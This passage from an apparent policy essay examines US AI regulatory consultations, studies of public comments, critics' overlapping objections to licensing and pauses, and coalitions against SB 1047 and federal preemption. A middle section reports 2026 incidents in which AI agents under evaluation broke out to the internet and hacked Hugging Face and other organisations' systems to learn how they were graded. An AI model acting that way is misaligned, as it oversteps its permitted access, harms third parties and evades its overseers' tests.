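The September 2024 proposal was much closer to the compute thresholds that critics had been attacking. In it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, proposed making the reporting duties in Biden's executive order a standing regulation.

A company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to start within six months. It would also have had to report any computing cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. The bureau could then have asked about the company's security measures, who owned the weights, and the results of safety tests.

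The imaginary company Tern would have had to report its training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. It would probably not have had to report its cluster, which performs 10^19 operations per second. The rule would have covered clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. Most clusters run well below their maximum, but Tern's would have had to run at less than a tenth of its maximum to be covered. The rule would not have delayed the training or the release. Even Dean Ball had thought compute thresholds might work for this kind of reporting.

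This was also the only one of the three dockets in which commenters could ask for a different number or definition in an actual rule. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order the following January, before the bureau had issued a final rule, so there is no final text to compare with the comments. The revocation removed the policy the rule was meant to carry out, regardless of how persuasive the comments were.

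### The AI Action Plan

Trump's White House instead asked for help choosing the actions needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* page, which archives the replies. It also wanted to avoid unnecessary burdens on the industry. Anyone who thought the country should build less AI would have had to reject the premise of the question.

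More than 10,000 people and organisations replied. The White House (2025) said the volume reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the replies closely and used a language model to classify all 10,068. Four of them show how far apart the commenters were:

| Commenter | Risk it emphasised | Objection | What it wanted instead |
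|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Abuse of AI by police and other public bodies | Agencies buy systems without public scrutiny | Public notice and comment before an agency adopts a system |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Rules that hold back developers | Regulation would rest on "speculative fear" | Few rules until concrete harms appear |
| OpenAI | Slower innovation | States are creating a "patchwork of regulations" | A federal law that overrides state laws |
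| Anthropic | Theft or hostile use of powerful models | Security and government testing need strengthening | Compulsory tests for serious national security risks, and strict export controls |

Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about speculation closely resembles one CDT made to NTIA a year earlier. CDT was objecting to broad rules for open models, while Andreessen Horowitz argued that regulators should generally wait for proof of harm. EFF thought AI was already causing harm in policing and surveillance.

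The clearest disagreement was over impact assessments, in which a company studies how a system might affect people before using it. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, wanted these assessments and audits for bias to be legally enforceable. IBM preferred voluntary ones. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, called the assessments a "gut punch to startups". The three were arguing about the kind of rule that scholars of near-term harms had often proposed as a better alternative to licensing, and their dispute had little to do with catastrophic risk or compute thresholds.

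The companies also disagreed among themselves. Meta opposed export controls on open model weights and said such controls would help China. Anthropic wanted tight export controls and warned that the theft of a single frontier model could make the existing controls useless. OpenAI, which had asked the Senate in 2023 to require licences for AI, wanted the federal government to stop states from regulating it.

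Some commenters seem to have chosen their words to suit the White House. A Harvard group concerned with democracy warned that AI could manipulate voters, and called this a threat to national security as well as to free societies. Anthropic described its proposed tests mainly in terms of national security. Both may have meant what they wrote, but comments written for an administration that cares about AI dominance are weak evidence of which risks the commenters worry about most.

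The classification by Carvão and colleagues has a related problem. They told the language model to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it stressed American leadership in international competition. Since the White House had asked about dominance, the label partly measures how closely commenters addressed the question.

The "civil society" category is also very broad. It contains 9,318 of the 9,583 retained comments, including those from individuals, universities, JPMorgan, PepsiCo and every trade association. The Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 1047, is in the same category as EFF. The finding that civil society wants more accountability than industry does is plausible, but the totals cannot show what civil rights groups in particular wanted.

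The researchers discarded 485 comments as vague, off-topic or unserious. One of these commenters wrote that "AI has no place in the future of America" and called the technology a scam. Excluding that comment made sense in a study of policy proposals, since it contained none. But the exclusions also left out people who reject AI entirely, a view that some prominent critics defend at length.

Another 463 comments stayed in the data although they made no detailed recommendations. Many of these commenters accused AI companies of stealing creative work or feared for jobs and the environment. Some wanted to halt AI development. Like the campaigners against data centres, these people could support a moratorium for reasons that have little to do with losing control of AI.

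### What the White House did with the replies

The administration published its plan on 23 July 2025. *AI in every home*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy workers, compared the plan with 755 comments from organisations. Many organisations had asked for AI education, more electricity for data centres and cooperation between government and business, and the plan included all three.

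The plan left out three other common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. IAPP found that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were concerned about copyright, so the large majority of replies raised a subject that the plan didn't cover.

The plan gave OpenAI and other developers part of what they wanted. It could not override state law, but it directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some kinds of funding. Anthropic had asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute. The institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the plan gave it a role in testing frontier models for national security risks but did not make the tests compulsory.

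The plan also called for officials to review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation, and to seek changes to the commission's past orders where appropriate. This works against Chilson and Whitehair's proposal to leave models alone and punish the harm they cause. Their approach needs a regulator willing to bring cases, and the plan made the commission, one of the main candidates for that role, more cautious.

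An earlier NTIA consultation had a very different outcome. In 2023 the office asked how to hold AI developers accountable and received more than 1,400 comments. Its March 2024 report recommended that the government require independent audits of high-risk systems. The two consultations covered different questions, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the change of president between the two reports is a more obvious explanation for their differences than a change in public opinion.

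### How much evidence commenters supply

Some scholars fear that companies control regulation by overwhelming officials with technical information, a form of regulatory capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 AI-related federal dockets. They extracted the citations from 2,664 comments and compared different kinds of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

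A typical business comment had about four citations. The paper's estimates imply these numbers for other comments of the same length:

| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times as many | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
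| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Civil society groups cited more of every kind of source than businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies describe their own experience and leave the legal arguments to their associations.

Businesses did not stand out for citing themselves either. Of the 38 commenters who produced 55 per cent of all self-citations, 13 were civil society organisations and 10 were businesses. But 64 per cent of the research that businesses cited from their own work had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38 per cent for universities.

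This is good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm AI regulators with references. It is weaker evidence that companies have less influence. A developer can describe the cost of a safety test from its own accounts without citing anybody, and the official reading the comment may find that more useful than ten journal articles. Companies can also make their case in private meetings. Tran and colleagues did not try to measure whether any citation changed an official's mind.

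The study also groups comments by the kind of organisation that wrote them, rather than by what the organisation wanted. CDT, MIRI and the Abundance Institute are all nonprofits, but they gave NTIA very different advice. The study therefore cannot show whether scholars of present harms, accelerationists or people worried about catastrophe supply the best evidence.

Most of the public is missing from the study too. The researchers started with 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 that were under two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. Many of the excluded comments probably came from the Action Plan docket, where thousands of people wrote about copyright. The study also left out dockets that produced no government response, which probably excludes the one for the Commerce Department's reporting rule.

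The study also removed mass campaigns. Its example is a pair of nearly identical letters, one from an artist in the animation industry and one from a small business owner. Both accused OpenAI and Google of wanting special exemptions from copyright law and said AI systems had taken their work without permission or payment. Earlier research found that such campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules, so removing them is reasonable in a study of evidence. But form letters are one of the main ways people without a policy staff take part, and these letters expressed a complaint that scholars of near-term harms have made for years.

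### Whether agencies listen

Aaronson and Moreno compared the NTIA docket with consultations on AI in Australia and Colombia. They looked at who responded, how each government publicised its request, and whether it showed what it had done with the answers.

The US received 326 comments, roughly one per million people. Australia received 510 written submissions, about one per 50,000 residents, and Colombia received 73. Australia also held roundtables and an online town hall that attracted 345 participants. Its consultation overlapped with a scandal over Robodebt, an automated system that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, and the authors think this may have made people more eager to respond.

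Colombia allowed just over a week for comments and published its final plan six days later. Officials said the comments had improved the plan, but its structure and content matched the draft. Australia published a detailed account of the comments and linked the concerns raised to specific measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards.

The paper concluded that none of the three governments had been truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, given the expert group. The paper's method also relies on governments explaining how they used comments, so it would miss an official who took a good idea from a comment without saying so. Its findings are better evidence that governments communicated poorly than that comments had no effect.

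In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect directly. They collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026, on subjects from fisheries to the internet. They used language models to match claims in the comments with the text of proposed and final rules.

When an agency had changed a provision, 10.8 per cent of the comments matched to it contained wording that the agency adopted, and the agency responded to the substance of another 12 per cent in its own words. For provisions added since the proposal, the figures were 26 and 32 per cent. Human reviewers checked some of the cases in which the model had found adopted wording and agreed with 80 per cent of them, so the true figures for direct adoption may be somewhat lower.

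These percentages leave out comments on provisions the agency kept or dropped, so they do not show that a commenter has a one-in-ten chance of rewriting a rule. Where both versions of a rule were available, agencies kept about half of the proposed provisions unchanged, deleted 43 per cent and modified only 8 per cent. An agency may also adopt a commenter's phrase because it already agreed with the idea, or because both took the phrase from the same law.

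Tran and colleagues describe less encouraging findings from Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which Love attributes to a wish to protect the rule in court.

Spangher and colleagues' method cannot determine whether commenters influenced the three AI dockets. It compares a proposed rule with the final one, but NTIA and the White House proposed no rule, and the Commerce Department never finalized the one it proposed.

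## Where do the three critiques agree, and where do they only sound alike?

Scholars of present harms, accelerationists and companies share five objections. They say that a pause, a licence or a compute threshold would entrench large firms, regulate models when the law should regulate uses, hurt open models, prove unenforceable, or respond to a speculative risk. One simple test of how much two critics agree is whether each would support the rule if legislators fixed the problem they both object to.

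Anthropic came round to California's SB 1047 in 2024, with some reservations, after legislators rewrote the parts it disliked. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo welcomed the same amendments but still opposed the bill. The problems that legislators fixed were therefore not their only reason for opposing it. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a critic may have several objections or think an amendment inadequate.

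### Entrenching large firms

| Critic | Premise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah Myers West, AI Now Institute | A few companies already have too much power, and a licence might shield them from lawsuits | Liability and antitrust action |
| Marc Andreessen, accelerationist investor | Government protection would create a cartel | No licences and few new rules |
| Chamber of Progress, trade association | SB 1047's safety duties would favour the largest companies | Public computing for researchers and start-ups |

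West and Andreessen could oppose the same licence while blaming different people. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups. West worries more about what the companies will do if the government is too lenient with them.

West objects that a licence would shield its holder. A licensing law could meet that objection by stating that a licence is no defence in court, though she might still prefer antitrust action.

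Legislators exempted small developers from SB 1047 to address the investors' objection, but Andreessen's firm still said the bill would burden start-ups. That position is defensible because many start-ups build products on models that larger companies give away, so a duty that discouraged Meta from publishing its models could hurt a start-up that had no duties itself. But this objection is about open models, and an exemption for small firms can't resolve it.

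When SB 53 exempted smaller developers from its main duties, three trade associations complained that small companies could also build dangerous models. An exemption like this reduces the advantage of large firms, which gives them a new reason to object.

### Regulating uses instead of models

| Critic | Premise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| EFF, civil liberties group | Police and other public bodies already abuse AI | Public notice and comment before an agency adopts a system |
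| Chilson and Whitehair, Abundance Institute | Particular people misuse models | Enforcement after someone causes concrete harm |
| IBM | Risk varies from one application to another | Rules for particular uses |

These remedies would apply at different times. Under EFF's proposal, a police force that wanted to use facial recognition would have to consult the public first. Under the Abundance Institute's, it could go ahead, and legal remedies would be available if someone was harmed.

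We can test whether the critics agree by proposing a rule on uses of AI and seeing who supports it. IBM and Mistral had both asked for such rules, but IBM later wanted impact assessments to be voluntary, and Mistral wanted Europe's rules on high-risk uses postponed. They agreed with civil rights groups only about what the law should not regulate.

Scholars of present harms don't all share the objection either. Timnit Gebru and her colleagues wanted the EU to regulate models, so removing every rule on models from the AI Act would have lost their support, though it would have pleased Mistral.

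### Protecting open models

| Critic | Premise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) | A few companies with closed models would decide what knowledge and expression to allow | Research on the risk that open models add, and narrow rules |
| Chilson and Whitehair | Publishing a model's weights is a form of speech | The same treatment for open and closed models |
| Meta | Developers could be liable for what strangers do with copies | No responsibility for copies outside the developer's control |

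The amendments to SB 1047 gave open developers only part of what they wanted. Meta still objected because it would have remained responsible for copies that people modified cheaply. The amendments therefore don't show whether Meta would have accepted a complete fix.

A complete fix would exempt anyone who publishes a model. If that model can help build a weapon, the exemption would remove the rule where its supporters think they need it most, because nobody can recall the copies. CDT's position leaves more room for compromise. CDT asked how much danger an open model adds to what is already available, so evidence that a particular model adds a great deal would give it a reason to accept limits on that model.

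Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar split in research papers. AI ethics papers tend to discuss open models in terms of liability and accountability, while AI safety papers concentrate on misuse. Researchers in both fields can therefore call for "governance of open models" and mean quite different things.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, running on a closed model, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the attack confirmed the company's long-held belief that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026). He is right that keeping a model's weights secret did not prevent this attack. But attackers can download open models too, and his company's business depends on those models.

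### Enforcement

| Critic | Premise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Training gets cheaper, so unlicensed developers will multiply | Stronger defences throughout society |
| Andreessen | China would continue while the West stopped | Faster development in the West |
| Amodei | Nobody can easily verify what an authoritarian state is doing | Short waits, evaluators inside companies, and export controls on chips |

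If inspectors could reliably detect every large training run in the world, that would answer only half of Amodei's objection, because he also thinks a pause is undesirable. Narayanan and Kapoor would still worry that licensing leaves everyone dependent on the same few models.

A committed accelerationist would see little harm in a pause that nobody obeys, but better enforcement would make it worse by delaying every benefit. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive's advice at a conference in September: "Run as fast as you can." Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, so he would have a commercial reason to say this even if every country had agreed to slow down.

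The AI company employees who signed the July statement on pacing began with the same difficulty and asked the US government to help solve it. A critic whose only objection is about enforcement should support that request.

### Speculation after the 2026 incidents

| Critic | Premise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bender | "AI" is a marketing term for unrelated technologies, and talk of thinking machines draws on science fiction | Rules on data, labour and companies' responsibility for their products |
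| Andreessen | Software doesn't want anything, so it will not decide to kill us | Faster development, with few rules until concrete harms appear |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Today's systems are not clever enough to control people | Better engineering and proper safety standards, but no slowdown |

Bender doubts what the technology can do, while Andreessen expects it to cure diseases and make people rich. This disagreement matters for present harms as well as future ones. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argued in February that the left had largely refused to engage seriously with AI and had ceded the debate to the right. If AI can do much of what its sellers promise, workers will face a larger threat to their jobs, and critics who dismiss what it can do will be badly prepared to help them.

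*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation in July and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. This was the first of several such incidents to be disclosed. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests.

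Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models did the same. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the connection was real. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work, picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review them. It found nothing else as severe. This suggests such incidents were rare, but an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, and the reviewer was from the same family of models as those under investigation.

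ABC News reported in August that only OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test, while the others disclosed by then had been given internet access, deliberately or by mistake. Testers had also removed safeguards to find the limits of what the models could do. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC that this was "cause for concern, but not in a science fiction-y way".

The incidents refute the claim that loss of control is purely hypothetical. They also weaken Andreessen's argument about desires, because the agents didn't need to want to hurt anyone. They were trying to complete tasks people had given them, and breaking into somebody else's computer looked like a way to do it. But the incidents don't show that AI has killed anyone or is likely to kill everyone. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety suggested a less extreme way AI could cause serious harm when he asked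 ABC how a rural hospital would defend itself if Hugging Face could not.

### Did any critic change position?

LeCun, by contrast, considered the incidents "totally preventable", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said that the agents did exactly what people had asked and that the closed test environments were "leaky and horribly designed".

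Anthropic accepts part of this. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A better test environment would have kept the models off the internet, but it wouldn't have changed what they were willing to do there, which matters because customers will want to give agents internet access.

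In October LeCun said in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). Governments do not let manufacturers decide whether a jet must meet safety standards. LeCun also thinks many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which is a strong reason to have outsiders inspect them. His claims support compulsory standards better than they support leaving the labs alone, but they give no reason for a pause.

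Kapoor and Narayanan responded with an essay of more than 13,000 words, which they described as "a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities". Their 2024 essay on model safety was mainly about misuse, so the new one extends their position to a subject they had mostly set aside, rather than retracting it.

Some critics of the industry could fit the incidents into their existing views. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer for plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, accepts in *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) that AI systems are already breaking out of containment. He recalls predicting in 2024 that a catastrophe was more likely to come from a failure to align AI with what people intend than from a malignant machine. He still thinks science-fiction scenarios mostly spread fear and do nothing to help people find realistic policies.

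Bender and Muldowney still called language models "synthetic text extruding machines" in late August, about a month after the first disclosures. Their essay was about whether people can use AI responsibly, so it is weak evidence of what they thought about the attacks.

Andreessen's firm took the danger of cyberattacks seriously but did not change its remedy. In 2025 it told the White House that regulation would rest on "speculative fear". In November 2026 its newsletter published *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), which argues that turning a software flaw into a working attack has become cheap while repairs have hardly got faster. Ezra and Zhang want products and policies that protect systems nobody can repair quickly, and they present six business opportunities. EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz proposes AI cyber defense for critical US operators* reports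 that in the same month the firm proposed an AI-based defence plan for a few hundred infrastructure operators and their shared suppliers, with company chiefs in charge.

Better defences would help whether an attack came from a criminal or a runaway agent. But the plan relies on potential victims to protect themselves and puts no duty on the developer whose agent attacked them. If the firm had opposed such duties only because the harm was speculative, the attacks should have made it more willing to accept them.

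Amodei's position changed most clearly. The attacks helped persuade him to call for a slowdown, but he had never thought the risk was speculative. The incidents changed his view of when to act, which is a much smaller change than LeCun or Andreessen would have to make.

### How far apart the research fields are

Two studies have measured the distance between researchers in AI safety and those in AI ethics, the field where most scholars of present harms work. The first, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 on safety or ethics. It then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers who had at least two papers in that set.

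They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Their separate figures for safety and ethics imply that, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers, and 17 crossed fields. If researchers had chosen co-authors regardless of field, about 49 would have crossed fields.

The gap is real but less complete than the headline figure makes it look. More than half of the authors in the network (2,328) had both safety and ethics keywords in their papers. The three percentages are consistent only if the calculation excluded these authors or assigned each of them to one side.

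Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the safety and ethics fields, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of that concentration arises because a few academics have a great many co-authors.

They also cite "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium" as a sign of common ground. In the same sentence they name Gebru's institute, DAIR, which published the best-known objection to the letter that proposed the moratorium.

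Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of papers instead of who wrote them. Their 1,775 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, and their 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

Few papers were hostile to the other field, and most of those came from the ethics side. About 26 ethics papers rejected the safety field's whole approach, while six safety papers rejected the ethics field's. Safety papers were more likely to mention the other field at all (40 per cent, against 25 per cent of ethics papers), but usually only in passing.

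The researchers then took the 163 papers that did more than ignore the other field and used a model to record each paper's position on particular risks and remedies. Of these positions, 71 per cent supported the risk or remedy, another 26 per cent accepted it with conditions, and only 1.4 per cent contested it. Even when these papers disagree, they seldom deny that a given risk is serious or a given remedy useful.

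That last result needs some caution, because nobody independently checked the model's record of positions. The researchers did check the earlier scores, but their agreement with the model was only moderate at first. It improved after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements. Both studies also describe academics, whose papers may be more polite than their testimony.

### Shared causes

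One reply to the quarrel is that present and future harms have the same causes. A company racing its competitors has a reason to shorten its tests for both racial bias and dangerous behaviour. A company that keeps outsiders away can conceal both its treatment of data workers and an accident in its laboratory. The papers on racing that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined largely agree that competition undermines precautions. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation between developers and states credible.

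Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, make the related argument that any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI should count as AI safety, whether the harm is a biased hiring tool or an autonomous agent that nobody can stop. Funders and governments would then judge each project on its merits, and political discussions of AI safety would include researchers working on both kinds of harm.

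Merging the two fields would help with measures that serve both purposes, such as outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. But a regulator with ten inspectors would still have to decide how many of them should examine hiring software. Problems with the same causes may also need different remedies. Better containment would have prevented some of the 2026 attacks, but it would not help an applicant whom a biased program rejects.

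### The missing quadrant

Kapoor and colleagues think the usual sides are arguing about the wrong thing. In November 2026 they drew a chart with one axis for how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society and another for how seriously that person takes the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and slow-changing organisations.

Many AI chief executives and some of their strongest critics take AI's potential seriously but the obstacles lightly, while defenders of existing institutions do the opposite. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the smaller group that takes both seriously, and they have founded a research organisation, STABL, to work from that position.

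Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast may expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly, and a sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years. The researchers accept the sceptic's point and ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

Their argument undermines a common accelerationist objection to a pause. If trials hold up a cure, a six-month pause in training models may delay the cure by much less than six months, and so cause fewer deaths than Andreessen's reasoning implies. The argument also weakens the expectation that a slowdown alone will keep society safe, since a country that does nothing with the extra time will be no better prepared when it ends.

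But the obstacles may slow harms less than benefits. A hospital has to approve, buy and learn to use an AI system before patients benefit from it, but OpenAI's agents did not need Hugging Face to adopt anything before they broke in. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that defenders can build obstacles for attackers too. They want a broad range of defences, with alignment as only one part and resilience, society's ability to withstand shocks, at the centre.

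Andreessen's firm and Kapoor and colleagues both want better defences, but their proposals have little else in common. The firm would put company chiefs in charge of protecting infrastructure and sees a market for new products. Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of the institutions that govern work, knowledge and public life, including some that may resist change.

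## Do the opposing critics form coalitions?

People use the word "coalition" for relationships of different strengths. The weakest is *parallel opposition*, in which groups oppose the same bill but may never have spoken. One group may use *borrowed arguments* from another, with or without its approval. Several may sign a *joint letter*, which shows that they agreed on its text when they signed it. The strongest is a *coordinated campaign*, in which groups share money or staff.

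The links between scholars of present harms and opponents of California's SB 1047 were mostly borrowed arguments. For example, Lofgren and Eshoo used Emily Bender's earlier testimony. People can cite a scholar without the scholar's consent, so signatures, donations and job histories are better evidence of a coalition.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In a 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of how opposites end up on the same side. His example was the laws in the American South that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could quietly give those politicians money.

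The model also predicts what form a rule will take. A bootlegger wants a ban on selling alcohol but would lose his customers if the law stopped people drinking it, so he will support some versions of a moral reform and resist others. Economists often cite American air pollution law as an example. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power stations had to install equipment to remove sulphur even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while mining interests in the eastern states, where much of the coal is high in sulphur, wanted to stop power stations from switching to cleaner western coal.

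Marc Andreessen used this model against supporters of AI rules in his June 2023 essay, calling executives who wanted licences bootleggers. He added that anyone who earns a salary or receives grants for spreading alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too. By that standard, Andreessen is also a bootlegger, because his firm owns stakes in AI companies. The standard is too broad, since nearly everyone in this debate earns a living from it.

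Yandle's model fits the opponents of SB 1047 about as well as it fits the supporters of licensing. Meta and Andreessen's firm had money at stake. University researchers worried about losing access to open models, and EFF worried about privacy and concentrated power. Governor Newsom mainly criticized the bill over how well it would protect the public, which is the kind of reason Yandle expected a politician to give.

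The Baptists and bootleggers in Yandle's model wanted the same law, whereas EFF wanted SB 1047 to become a bill about public computing. A company that opposes a rule can quote a moral argument even if nobody makes that argument about the rule. The model also cannot show who is right, because almost every law, and almost every decision not to pass one, benefits some business.

### Signatures against SB 1047

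The June 2024 letter criticising SB 1047's cost test came from a narrow group. The copy from the International Center for Law & Economics lists ten people. Nine worked for eight organisations, including the Abundance Institute, the R Street Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and ALEC Action, which is linked to a network of conservative state legislators. The tenth was a former White House economist. Most of the organisations favour free markets, and none works mainly on present harms from AI.

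The signers cited some support from the left, writing that civil society organisations "like the Center for American Progress" had backed open-source AI and linking to a comment in a federal docket. The Center for American Progress did not sign the letter, and supporting open-source AI does not necessarily mean opposing a particular safety bill.

Eight organisations wrote to Newsom on 27 August to ask for a veto. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), they said they came "from across the ideological spectrum". The Chamber of Progress calls itself centre-left, and TechFreedom is broadly libertarian. But NetChoice is a trade association, Engine speaks for start-ups, and the Bay Area Council and Silicon Valley Leadership Group represent business. The other two were R Street and the Context Fund. The signatories differed more in their party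 politics than in the interests they represented, and again no near-term harms group signed.

The AI Alliance also asked for a veto, arguing that SB 1047 would burden open-source developers. IBM and Meta launched the alliance with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including Hugging Face, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and campaigners together. This membership does not show that the coalition against the bill was equally broad, because only the alliance's own name appears at the end of the statement, and individual members may not have approved its lobbying.

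AI companies and scholars of present harms came closest to a joint text with Mozilla's October 2023 statement on safety and openness. Deborah Raji, who studies failures of AI systems already in use, signed it. So did Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive. They warned that the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

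People signed that statement as individuals, just over three months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Their signatures show that they agreed about the value of openness, but not that they would oppose the same laws. Around that time, Mistral was lobbying against the European AI model rules that Timnit Gebru and her colleagues had asked for.

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The ban was section 43201(c) of a large budget bill, and it left the Energy and Commerce Committee on 14 May, according to Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025).

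The proposed federal ban on state AI laws gave safety and civil rights groups a reason to cooperate, even if they disagreed about which harm was worse. It would have covered laws on hiring software and children's chatbots as well as frontier models. Because Congress had passed neither kind of law, a safety group hoping to replace SB 1047 and a civil rights group seeking bias audits could both have lost their best chance of passing anything.

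The letters combined different concerns. EPIC (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and more than 140 other organisations signed one that mentioned discrimination and "unpredictable safety risks" in the same sentence. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised it, and its *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* lists the Alphabet Workers Union among the signers. Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children's safety, led another letter with three partners, including Encode, the youth organisation that had sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reported on a third letter, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its allies.

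State politicians from both parties joined in. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* reports that the signers of their letter were split almost evenly between Republicans and Democrats.

| Date | Led by | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2025 | Demand Progress | More than 140 organisations, including tech workers, teachers and artists |
| 21 May 2025 | Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | 77 advocacy organisations |
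| June 2025 | Leadership Conference | More than 50 civil rights organisations, including the NAACP and Color Of Change |
| June 2025 | A Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota | 130 Republican, 129 Democratic and one independent state lawmakers |

The Tech Oversight Project (2025) also quoted objections from 40 state attorneys general and from Senator Hawley, who wanted states to be able to try different approaches. Legislators and attorneys general were defending the powers of their own offices, so their opposition does not show that they agreed with EPIC about discrimination or with Encode about catastrophe.

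Industry was divided over the ban. Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed it as too blunt, although he wanted a national transparency standard. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and performers, then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban altogether.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban on state AI laws. The margin exaggerates how many senators objected to overriding state laws in principle. Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, also voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Supporters of preemption tried again less than five months later.

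### The defence bill and the executive order

Republicans next tried to use the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In November 2025, Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* reported that they were again circulating language to override state AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was trying to add it to the bill, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*.

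The opposing coalition had grown. Demand Progress organised a new letter from more than 250 organisations, including Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the environmental group Friends of the Earth. The AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of 64 unions with nearly 15 million members, wrote separately to defend states' ability to protect workers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), which lobbies for AI safety laws, helped unions make their own case by hosting another labour letter on its website. That letter was about automated systems in general and warned of a threat to "the rights and safety of American workers".

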